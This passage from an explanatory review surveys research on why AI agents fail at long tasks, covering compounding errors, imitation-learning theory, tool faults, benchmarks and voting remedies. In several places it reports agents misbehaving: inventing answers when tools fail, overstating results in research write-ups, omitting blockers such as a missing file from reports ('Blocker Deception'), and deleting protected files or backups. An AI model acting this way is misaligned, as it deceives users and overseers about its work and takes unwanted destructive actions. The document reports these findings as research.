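| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 99.81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly | 6 words at most | about 96% at most |

GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet differ by a factor of five in the length of task they can complete, but by only 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step. Sums are unusual because a model can add the numbers in any order, or several at once, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. Models that answered directly could not reliably multiply even two matrices. Thinking before answering substantially lengthened the chains that models could complete, as it had with sums.

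### The same opening steps in a longer task

A mistake can make later steps go worse, but added length may also make a task harder from the start. To test this, Zhao compared the same opening steps in a short task and a long one. The comparison tests the prefix assumption, which must hold for METR's data to be read as a hazard within a task.

The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the current value by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. Zhao's software built the lists so that every value stays between 0 and 9, which keeps the arithmetic equally simple throughout. Each 48-step task starts with the same 24 steps as its 24-step version. Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, attempted each version of 100 tasks eight times.

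It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. Accumulated errors can't explain this gap, because both versions have the same number of earlier steps where errors could occur. Two more experiments with new tasks found gaps of 9.5 to 14 percentage points. Tasks of 24 steps were too easy for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, so Zhao used 48 and 96 steps, and the gap on the first 48 was 31.5 points.

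Doubling the task lengthens the lists in the prompt and requires the model to produce more values. To separate these two changes, Zhao used prompts that contained the long lists but asked for only the first half of the values. These prompts needed an extra sentence telling the model where to stop, so Zhao also tested the short task with that sentence added to measure the sentence's effect.

| Change to the task | Loss on the opening steps, Qwen3-8B | Loss on the opening steps, gpt-oss-20b |
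|---|---|---|
| Longer lists in the prompt | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| More values to produce, without the extra sentence | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Extra sentence on the short task | −3.3 points (a gain) | 3.3 points |
| Total | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists account for the whole loss, although they add only 144 tokens to the prompt, far less text than researchers usually mean by a long context. The model also wrote 1.42 times as much when the lists were longer, so the experiment does not show whether it had trouble finding the right entry or made mistakes in the longer reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, having to produce more values also added to the loss. Some of that loss came from attempts with no readable answer, which made up 69 of the 800 attempts at the longest setting. Even if all 69 had been correct on the opening steps, the total gap would have been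 at least 22.8 points.

Zhao also checked whether mistakes become more frequent within a single attempt. If the chance of failing at each step is constant, the chance of getting through 48 steps is the square of the chance of getting through 24. In the initial experiment, Qwen3-8B's success over 48 steps was about 50 percentage points below what a constant failure rate predicts, and gpt-oss-20b's success over 96 steps was 13 points below. Failures therefore came faster in the second half, at least on some of the tasks.

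The later steps were not inherently harder. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, Qwen3-8B failed on only 1.4% to 4.6% of each block of six steps, about as often as in an ordinary 24-step task. The fresh start shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, so either change could explain the lower failure rate. In practice, someone would also have to check that the starting value was correct.

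Models may lose some accuracy on longer tasks even when the steps don't depend on each other. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B lists of unrelated sums with every number written out, so that no answer relied on a previous one. When the list grew from 24 to 48 sums, accuracy on the first 24 fell by 3.6 points from 99.9%. Zhao notes that Li and colleagues (2026) also found models do worse on independent problems when solving several together. Success can therefore fall with length partly because the model has more to keep track of, rather than because mistakes build on one another. Splitting the work into separate requests might avoid this part of the loss.

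### Longer tasks on websites, computers and robots

Running sums and number chains involve no tools or environment. For their benchmark, HORIZON (April 2026), Wang and colleagues lengthened more realistic tasks in four settings: websites, an operating system, databases, and a simulated pair of robot arms. They used two methods. The first was to insert required steps, such as an extra permission check before changing a file or an extra filter in a database query. The second, which suited websites and robots, was to join several independent tasks into one, such as looking up the cost of a cancelled order and then adding a product to a wish list. Joining tasks can also create extra work, since the robot has to avoid knocking over one stack while building another.

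The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet fell slowly at first as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply towards zero. The sharp drop came after very little lengthening in web and robot tasks, but later in operating-system and database tasks. In the robot simulation, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 93% of the shortest tasks, then 41%, 26% and 7% as they got longer. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the rates were 96%, 26%, 11% and 4%.

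This drop is much steeper than repeated multiplication predicts. At 93% success on each short task, an agent would have to complete about 34 of them in a row before its overall success fell to 7%, and the simulation contained only three cubes to move. Joining the tasks must therefore have made them harder, for example because the order in which the robot moved the cubes began to matter. The model also had no chance to recover from errors in the robot test, because it wrote the complete plan before the simulator carried it out and got no feedback on whether a grasp had failed. The success rates probably come from small samples, since all of them are consistent with 27 attempts at each length.

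The choice of starting tasks may exaggerate the decline on websites and in the operating system. Wang and colleagues began with tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in an initial run. Some of those successes were presumably lucky, so the model would probably have done somewhat worse on a second run even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

Another, larger experiment from 2026 compared tasks of different lengths, with ten open models making 23,392 attempts at 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. With a standard scaffold, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones. It was 52.1% on very long tasks, which take a person two hours or more. The three best models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, still succeeded on about 80% of their attempts at very long tasks. However, each length used different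 tasks, so the experiment didn't test the effect of making the same task longer.

The average results don't support the researchers' conclusion that success fell faster than independent errors would predict. The researchers assumed that medium tasks are twice as long as short ones and long tasks four times as long. On that assumption, compounding each model's short-task success rate predicts average success of about 62% on medium tasks and 46% on long ones. The actual averages were 60% and 51%. Some individual models did fall faster, such as Mistral Nemo, which went from 53.5% on short tasks to 12.1% on medium ones.

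The kind of work mattered more than its length. On a score that gives partial credit, software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest groups, while document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. In a pilot, document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed 4 to 8 tool uses, while software tasks that take a person the same time needed 15 to 25. A task that takes a person a long time may therefore involve few dependent steps for an agent.

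### What went wrong in the long tasks

Wang and colleagues also sorted failed trajectories into seven categories, because a success rate doesn't show why an agent failed. Following industrial risk analysis, they distinguished process failures, which arise while the agent works, from design failures, which reflect limits in how its makers built it.

| Category | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Process | A command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
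| Instruction | Process | Told to change all file permissions except the user's own, the agent changes every file |
| Planning error | Process | During a database migration, the agent deletes the backup before the data have finished copying |
| History error accumulation | Process | A command fails silently, and the agent runs further commands that depend on it |
| Memory limitation | Design | The history outgrows the context, and figures the agent read earlier drop out |
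| Catastrophic forgetting | Design | The agent deletes a protected file although the instruction not to is still in its context |
| False assumption | Design | The agent invents a name and email address to complete a form |

Reading thousands of long trajectories by hand would take too much time, so Wang and colleagues had a language model assign the categories and checked it on 40 failures. The model agreed quite well with one human annotator, at a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts who labelled a set of 40 using the same categories agreed with each other noticeably less, at 0.61. Forty cases are too few to test how well the model recognises rare categories.

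Planning errors were the most common type, making up 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. GPT-5-mini had more memory failures (18%, against 2%), while Claude 4 Sonnet more often mishandled the environment. Wang and colleagues attribute 72.5% of all failures to process and 27.5% to design. But by the counts in their appendix, design failures made up about 15% of the total (20.8% of GPT-5-mini's 1,145 failures and 6.6% of Claude 4 Sonnet's 850). One chart also attributes the same counts to two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exact split is therefore unreliable, but process failures outnumber design failures in both sets of figures.

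History error accumulation, the category closest to the error-compounding explanation, made up 0.1% of failures in operating-system tasks and did not occur elsewhere. This low share does not show that errors rarely compound. The table's examples for this category and for environment failures describe almost the same event, in which a command fails unnoticed and later commands depend on it. The labelling rule for the published examples is to identify the immediate cause at the point where the attempt went wrong, so a planning mistake that ruins 20 later steps may count only as a planning error.

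Sinha and colleagues got a very different result when they looked for self-conditioning in existing notes on failed attempts. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a shopping benchmark) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation). They included overlong plans and misjudged progress if these seemed to result from the agent's earlier output, whereas Wang and colleagues would probably have labelled many of the same failures as planning errors. Neither set of labels shows how often an early mistake caused the final failure, because the researchers did not correct the mistake and run the agent again.

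### Larger models or better-designed agents

Sinha and colleagues expect larger models and more thinking to keep extending the tasks that models can complete. Wang and colleagues doubt that stronger base models will be enough, and call for better planning, checks during execution and memory that retains early instructions. They point out that the gap between their two models shrank on long tasks in three of the four settings. But both success rates were then close to zero, so the gap could only be small. They also tested only two models from different companies, rather than small and large versions of the same one, so their results are weak evidence of what scaling can do.

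The two groups also measured different abilities. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan, which removed the kind of failure that Wang and colleagues saw most often. Larger models could execute plans much better and still choose bad ones. It is equally possible that planning improves with size and thinking, but neither experiment tested this.

Progress since then somewhat favours the more optimistic view. METR's 50% horizon rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about a week for the best models of November 2026. Developers also changed training methods and scaffolds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of model size. It does show that the sharp drops seen in GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were not a lasting limit for agents in general.

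None of the experiments that lengthened tasks included models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. The most capable model Sinha and colleagues tested was GPT-5, from August 2025. Zhao's experiments were published in November 2026 but used two small open models from 2025. The lengths at which these models failed are therefore a poor guide to when current models will fail. The methods should remain useful for longer, because anyone with access to a new model can edit its history or compare how it handles the same opening steps in a shorter and a longer version of a task.

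### What the artificial tasks leave out

An agent that can run code could total 2,000 numbers with a short program and avoid most of the errors in a running sum. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that tools can take over such work, but note that some reasoning is hard to turn into a program and that even choosing the right tools takes reliable execution. They describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

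In real work, an agent may also have many possible actions and several good plans, and a detour may do no harm. A running sum has one correct answer at each turn, and the score for a complete task gives no credit for correcting a mistake. This makes errors easy to count but may overstate the harm they do in work where the agent can undo them. The artificial tasks can also understate the difficulty, because nothing changes while the model works, including the word values in the dictionary. In a real job, a database team might rename a column halfway through.

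None of these experiments varied how familiar the work was while keeping its length the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that long tasks lead agents into situations increasingly unlike those they met earlier in the same attempt, and they describe long-horizon failure as partly a problem of generalisation. Their experiment can't test that idea.

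## Theory and experiments on situations absent from training

A situation can fall outside an agent's training in three ways. The environment may change while the task stays familiar, for example when the database team renames a column, the payment system gets a new interface, or a delivery file goes missing. The task may be new, as when an agent that has learned to pay invoices has to negotiate with a bankrupt supplier's administrator. Or the agent may reach an unfamiliar state through its own mistake. An agent that has paid the full $18,400 for the boxes has to get $1,840 back, and if it learned from careful clerks' records, it may have seen few examples of recovering money.

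As a task gets longer, an agent becomes more likely to reach states caused by its own mistakes, even if nothing changes in the outside world. These states therefore link two explanations for failure, unfamiliar situations and compounding errors. The theory about them is also older than the theory about other situations absent from training.

### How one slip can lead to many

In imitation learning, a model learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Developers do this when they fine-tune an agent on successful trajectories. Machine learning usually assumes that a model will face the same kinds of situations in use as in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that imitation learning breaks this assumption, because the learner's actions influence what it sees next. In a racing game, one of their two test problems,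 a learner that steers slightly wrong may soon see the edge of the road from an angle missing from the expert's demonstrations.

Let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations the expert met, and T the number of steps. If the learner made errors at the same rate everywhere, it would make Tε mistakes on average. Ross and Bagnell showed that it can make as many as T²ε. For a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100 mistakes, compared with 1 if the error rate stayed constant.

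A hundred mistakes in 100 steps is a true worst case, because every step is wrong. It occurs if the learner always gets the first step wrong and never recovers. In the expert's situations, the same learner would get only the first step wrong, so its average error rate there is still 1%. If the learner instead has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and gets everything wrong after its first slip, the chance that step t is wrong is 1 − 0.99^t, which adds up to about 37 mistakes over 100 steps. The quadratic growth is easier to see on short tasks. This learner makes 0.53 mistakes on average over 10 steps and 1.97 over 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a milder example, in which the chance of error climbs towards one half instead of one. The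 formula for that example gives about 29 mistakes over 100 steps.

The learner with a constant 1% risk of error per step still completes all 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, as p^n predicts. The quadratic bound concerns how much goes wrong after the first mistake, which matters most in work that can tolerate one mistake but not thirty. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agents, concludes that failures compound nonlinearly with task length, which is consistent with both the quadratic bound and p^n.

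### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

For the invoice agent, an accountant would look at the overpaid invoice and demonstrate how to recover the money. The next version of the agent would then have an example to follow.

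With enough rounds of DAgger, the learner's extra cost over a task of T steps is at most about uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the learner's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to task length. At a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 1 for u = 1 and 5 for u = 5. If a mistake is irreversible, even the expert can't recover from it, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to 100. A 1% error rate may also be harder to achieve in the states the learner reaches than in those the expert visits.

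Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that quadratic growth is not inherent in learning from demonstrations. They analyse learners that use the same parameters at every step and train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving the expert's action a low probability. Language models normally meet both conditions. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with the length of the task, and consulting the expert during training can't improve on this without further assumptions. But the proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Quadratic growth also remains possible when the expert's choices vary, as those of human clerks presumably do. Only experiments can therefore establish whether it occurs in language models.

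Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tried DAgger on coding agents. Their students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family served as the teacher. At each turn, chance decided whether the student or the teacher acted, with the teacher's share shrinking over time. The teacher also gave its own preferred action in every state, for the student to learn from. The researchers then tested the students on 466 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified:

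| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the teacher's trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Teacher scores the student's own trajectories | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues also measured drift directly by comparing the 4B student's choices with the teacher's in states the student had reached by itself. With plain imitation, the gap shrank from about 0.27 to 0.10 on their scale, then widened to 0.126 as training went on. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This is what the theory predicts, but training on the student's own states can't fully explain the results, because the method in the third row also does this and barely improved on imitation for the smaller student. Li and colleagues suggest that weak students get stuck early when they act alone, so the teacher ends up correcting hopeless attempts.

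### How far reinforcement learning fills the gap

Reinforcement learning also trains an agent on its own trajectories, including the ones that go wrong, so it can teach recovery without an expert. But the agent usually gets a single reward at the end, which doesn't identify the step that caused a failure. If all its attempts at a task fail, it learns little from any of them. For example, training can make an agent notice overpayments and recover the money more often, but it needs some successful attempts to reinforce.

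It also learns mainly about the environments in which it practises. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, which are averages over eight attempts per task:

| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
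|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 points | 4.8 points |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 14.9 points | 5.9 points |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 47.3 points | 6.7 points |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 points | 3.1 points |
| BabyAI (a grid world) | 21.8 points | −3.2 points |

Training in one environment can even worsen performance in another. After the model trained in the grid world, its shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. This model coped much better with harder tasks in a familiar environment than with a new environment. Training it only on easier shopping tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

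Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, report better transfer. They trained an agent to use a code interpreter on mathematics problems alone, and its skill carried over to other domains. Their method gives the agent a standardised tool interface, whereas Xi and colleagues changed the available actions and the form of the observations along with the subject. The two results are compatible if agents transfer reasoning more easily than they adapt to new interfaces. Xi and colleagues also found that training in several environments gave better overall results than training in one. Leading developers can train on far more environments than either group used, so the sizes of these gaps probably don't apply to current frontier models.

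### Broken tools and changed interfaces

Researchers can change an agent's environment at a chosen moment by altering what a tool returns, a method called fault injection. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, did this in 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. Six models, from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, made 1,920 attempts. Each faulty attempt contained one of four faults, and later tool calls worked normally. The table shows how often agents treated the result as a problem, and how often they left the environment in the same final state as in a run without a fault:

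| Fault | Treated as a problem | Same final state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Tool times out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool disappears | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Parameter has a new name | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Tool returns a plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

The first row is the baseline. Because agents vary from run to run, two fault-free runs of the same task ended differently more than a third of the time. Compared with that baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Agents coped well with the renamed parameter by reading the error message and correcting the call, which took about two extra steps. The wrong values look harmless in the last column partly because the tool had done its work and only its report was false. A wrong figure that an agent merely passes on to the user doesn't change the final state.

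Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the agents' answers instead. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 30 tasks with real files and databases, and introduced nine types of fault across 2,100 runs. The agents gave the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs. In 6% to 26%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, and in the rest they reported the problem or gave no result. When a tool refused access to a file, the agents made up an answer 15% of the time and failed honestly 78% of the time. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave a false answer 38% of the time. In one such run, an agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

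Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. The type of fault explained about 6% of the variation in false answers, 1.6 times as much as the model, which explained about 4%. Other factors therefore accounted for most of the variation. DeepSeek-V4 also gave false answers in far fewer runs than Claude Haiku 4.5 (5.5% against 19%), although the two recovered about equally often.

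*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found a similar pattern with 12 types of fault. The best of the five agents tested passed 105 of 120 scenarios, and the weakest passed 77. When agents failed, they usually used wrong tool results confidently rather than crashing.

The evidence on whether thinking helps is mixed. Kraishan compared each thinking model with a sibling model that answers directly. The thinking models were 9 percentage points less likely to treat faults as problems and 10 points more likely to change their next action, but they recovered no more often. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents gave false answers 8 points more often when they could not write out their reasoning. The results may differ partly because Kraishan used what an agent wrote after a fault to judge whether it had noticed. A thinking model that spotted the problem and adjusted without comment would count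 as having missed it.

These experiments give only limited support to the idea that unfamiliar situations defeat agents. Timeouts and permission errors are common in the text and code that models learn from, so a fault can disrupt a task without being unfamiliar. The missing tool may have hurt performance only because the agent needed it. The results do show that agents handle a changed environment much better when it produces an error message. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), earlier work on agents that query databases found that a raw error message helped about as much as detailed feedback. The dangerous changes are those that produce no error message, as in the silent database failures that Wang and colleagues describe.

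### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a more direct test of unfamiliar tasks. It consists of 135 handmade, turn-based games designed not to rely on cultural knowledge. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions, then carry what it learns to the next level. People can solve all the games, and an agent's score takes into account how many actions it needs compared with people.

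In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong in 160 recorded runs. Most often, the models saw what an action did but failed to work out the rule behind it. They also mistook new games for known ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions on moves that suited those games. In one game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what a click did. The second level required the real rule, but the model kept its wrong idea and never recovered. Two of the explanations in this report apply to that run, since the game was unfamiliar and an early error shaped everything that followed.

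By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's context management method, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's method, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than agents, even agents that could complete the games.

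The 37-point gap between scaffolds shows that part of what had looked like an inability to cope with novelty was a loss of memory between steps. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes, while OpenAI's method preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. With that method, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after a similar change.

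Astra's result refutes the claim that language-model agents cannot learn an unfamiliar environment while working in it, but it does not show how they would handle a supplier merger. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Players can also learn what a button does by pressing it, while an agent that tests a new bank account by paying it may send money to a fraudster. Developers had had months to study the public games, so the format may not have been new to Astra, even though the test used unpublished games.

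### Inventing a method that nobody has taught

Unlike games, whose rules a player can discover, research sometimes requires an idea that doesn't yet exist. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their results don't show that they could have invented it.

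Prime Intellect, an AI company, got a similar result when it had agents do research without internet access. The models, which included Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, differed greatly in how well they chose and interpreted experiments. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions resembled published techniques.

Both tests set a high standard. Epoch AI compared the models with a human success, and most human researchers who try to improve a training method presumably don't match the best recent one either. Low scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problem as much as its novelty. Models can sometimes handle novel situations, as Astra's results on unpublished games show. In a game, an agent sees the result of each move at once, but experiments on training methods give slow and noisy results, so an agent can pursue a bad idea for much longer.

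### Whether agents recognise what they cannot do

An agent will stop and ask about a merged supplier's new bank account only if it recognises that it doesn't know the answer and says so instead of guessing.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed at among those it didn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm published these figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

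The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so it isn't the share of all its answers that are wrong. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed on 59% of the rest would give a wrong answer to about 24% of all questions. Still, the spread from 4% to 59% suggests that frequent guessing is avoidable in leading models. The test covers single questions about facts, so it can't show whether Gemini 4 Argon would be equally cautious 50 steps into a workflow.

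Agents may also recognise an obstacle and leave it out of their report, which is as bad for the person relying on the result as if the agent had never noticed it. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, reduced it substantially, which suggests that the models could often have reported the obstacle. A missing file normally produces an error message, the kind of signal that the older agents in Kraishan's experiment noticed more than 90% of the time.

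OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as a model that fills routine gaps from context, asks when an answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user on consequential decisions. That policy would be right for the supplier merger if the agent correctly judges which decisions are consequential. But it may misjudge even basic facts about its situation, as Anthropic's Claude models did in 2026 when they mistook real computer systems for a simulation.

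### Defining unfamiliarity when training data are secret

Someone can blame any agent failure on a gap in the training data, but outsiders can't check that claim because the data are secret. The data are also so vast that almost any situation resembles something in them. If "out-of-distribution" just means whatever an agent got wrong, the explanation can't be refuted or used to predict failures.

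Researchers can partly avoid this problem by deciding what counts as unfamiliar before they run the test. Xi and colleagues knew which environments they had used for reinforcement learning, but they did not control Qwen2.5's earlier training data. All five environments date from 2017 to 2022, so that data may well have included descriptions of them. ARC Prize commissions new games, so each game is sure to be new, but its elements may not be. One of these games resembled Breakout, and GPT-5.5 ran into trouble because it mistook the new game for the familiar one.

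Epoch AI used dates to identify what was absent from training, since a model can't have learned a method that people developed after its training data ended. This is the clearest of the three criteria, but it soon stops applying to any given method. The newer models in the same test had already learned the one being tested.

Kraishan compares the same task with and without a change, which requires no knowledge of the training data. This measures how much harm the change does, but not whether unfamiliarity caused it. To test that, an experimenter could train two copies of a model, one with examples of a particular change and one without, and give both the same workflow at several lengths. If only the copy trained without the examples failed, and did so at every length, unfamiliarity would be the cause. If both copies failed more often as the workflow grew, length would have its own effect.

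## Experiments with remedies: checking, voting, splitting and rolling back

Most remedies for failures in long workflows leave the model as it is and change the scaffold around it. The scaffold can split the work into smaller pieces, ask the model the same question several times and take a vote, check results before the agent relies on them, or return the agent to a saved state. A company that deploys an agent can add any of these itself. Because the model has not changed, when one of these remedies works, the agent probably did not fail for lack of skill.

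### A million moves, one call at a time

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, reasoning models that had to list all the moves themselves almost always failed beyond five or six disks, or about 63 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that isn't trained to reason at length. Their scaffold worked like this:

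1. It sends the model the solving procedure, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model replies with one move and the resulting position.
3. An ordinary program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format.
4. The scaffold asks again until one answer leads every other by three votes.
5. It passes the winning position to a fresh call, which makes the next move.

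Splitting kept the error rate per move roughly constant however many disks there were, presumably because no call had a long history to read. But even one error in 1,000 moves would ruin a million-move solution, so the scaffold also needed the votes. Suppose each call is right with probability p, and every wrong call gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The first answer to lead by k votes is then right with probability

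1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

Each additional vote of required lead multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by p / (1 − p). At 99.9% accuracy, the odds are about a thousand to one for a single call, a million to one for a lead of two, and a billion to one for a lead of three. Over the whole puzzle, the formula gives these success rates:

| Required lead | 99% accuracy per call | 99.9% accuracy per call |
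|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no voting) | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 votes | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

A three-vote lead takes at least three calls per move, or more than three million for the whole puzzle. The calls for one move can run at the same time, but the moves must be made in order, so at two seconds per move the puzzle would take 24 days. The required lead grows slowly with the number of steps. If each call is 99.9% accurate, a 95% chance of success takes a lead of two votes for 1,000 steps and three for a million.

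Voting takes far more computation if each call handles many steps, because a vote is useful only if the whole answer is right. At 99% accuracy per step, a call that handles 1,000 steps gets them all right only about once in 23,000 attempts.

### Votes that share a mistake

These calculations assume that errors are independent and that every step is equally easy. An agent could also average 99% accuracy over 100 steps by being 99.6% accurate on 99 of them and 40% accurate on the last, where the other 60% of its answers all reflect the same misreading. Without voting, it completes the task 27% of the time. Requiring a lead of three votes almost eliminates errors on the easy steps, but the right answer wins the hard step only 23% of the time, so overall success falls to 23%. Raising the lead to five lowers it to 12%.

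The right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong answer; it doesn't need a majority. If the wrong 60% of votes were split evenly among six answers, requiring a lead of three votes would pick the right answer at least 90% of the time.

The Hanoi run contained one step of this kind, move 10,241. The right answer won only after 18 votes because some replies misidentified the bottom disk on a peg as the top one and proposed an illegal move. Meyerson and colleagues also counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been no more than one or two such moves. The count was much higher when the software accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and lower when it discarded them. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so length was a useful sign of error.

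Asking different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports similar agreement among models asked separately for trading signals.

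*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly correlation makes extra votes redundant. If the correctness of any two votes has correlation ρ, N votes are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, 15 votes are worth about four independent votes, and adding more can't raise that above five.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that all the models agree on the same wrong answer, which counting votes can never reveal. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a comparison of 67 models, found that at least one model was nearly always right on multiple-choice questions. But on some open-ended mathematics and coding problems, every model was wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers could help. Business work is usually more like the open-ended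 problems. With the reused column name, for example, every model that queries the database will get 2,000 boxes, so they will all vote to pay $18,400.

### Larger pieces and a record outside the context

The Hanoi puzzle is unusually easy to split. It has a known procedure, its complete state fits in three short lists, and software can check whether two answers match. Two good emails to a supplier will rarely have the same wording, so another model would have to judge whether they say the same thing, and it could be wrong. Someone also has to decide what the steps are. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model split multiplication problems by itself and vote on each split. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But arithmetic also has exact answers, and they leave open which kinds of work can't be split this way.

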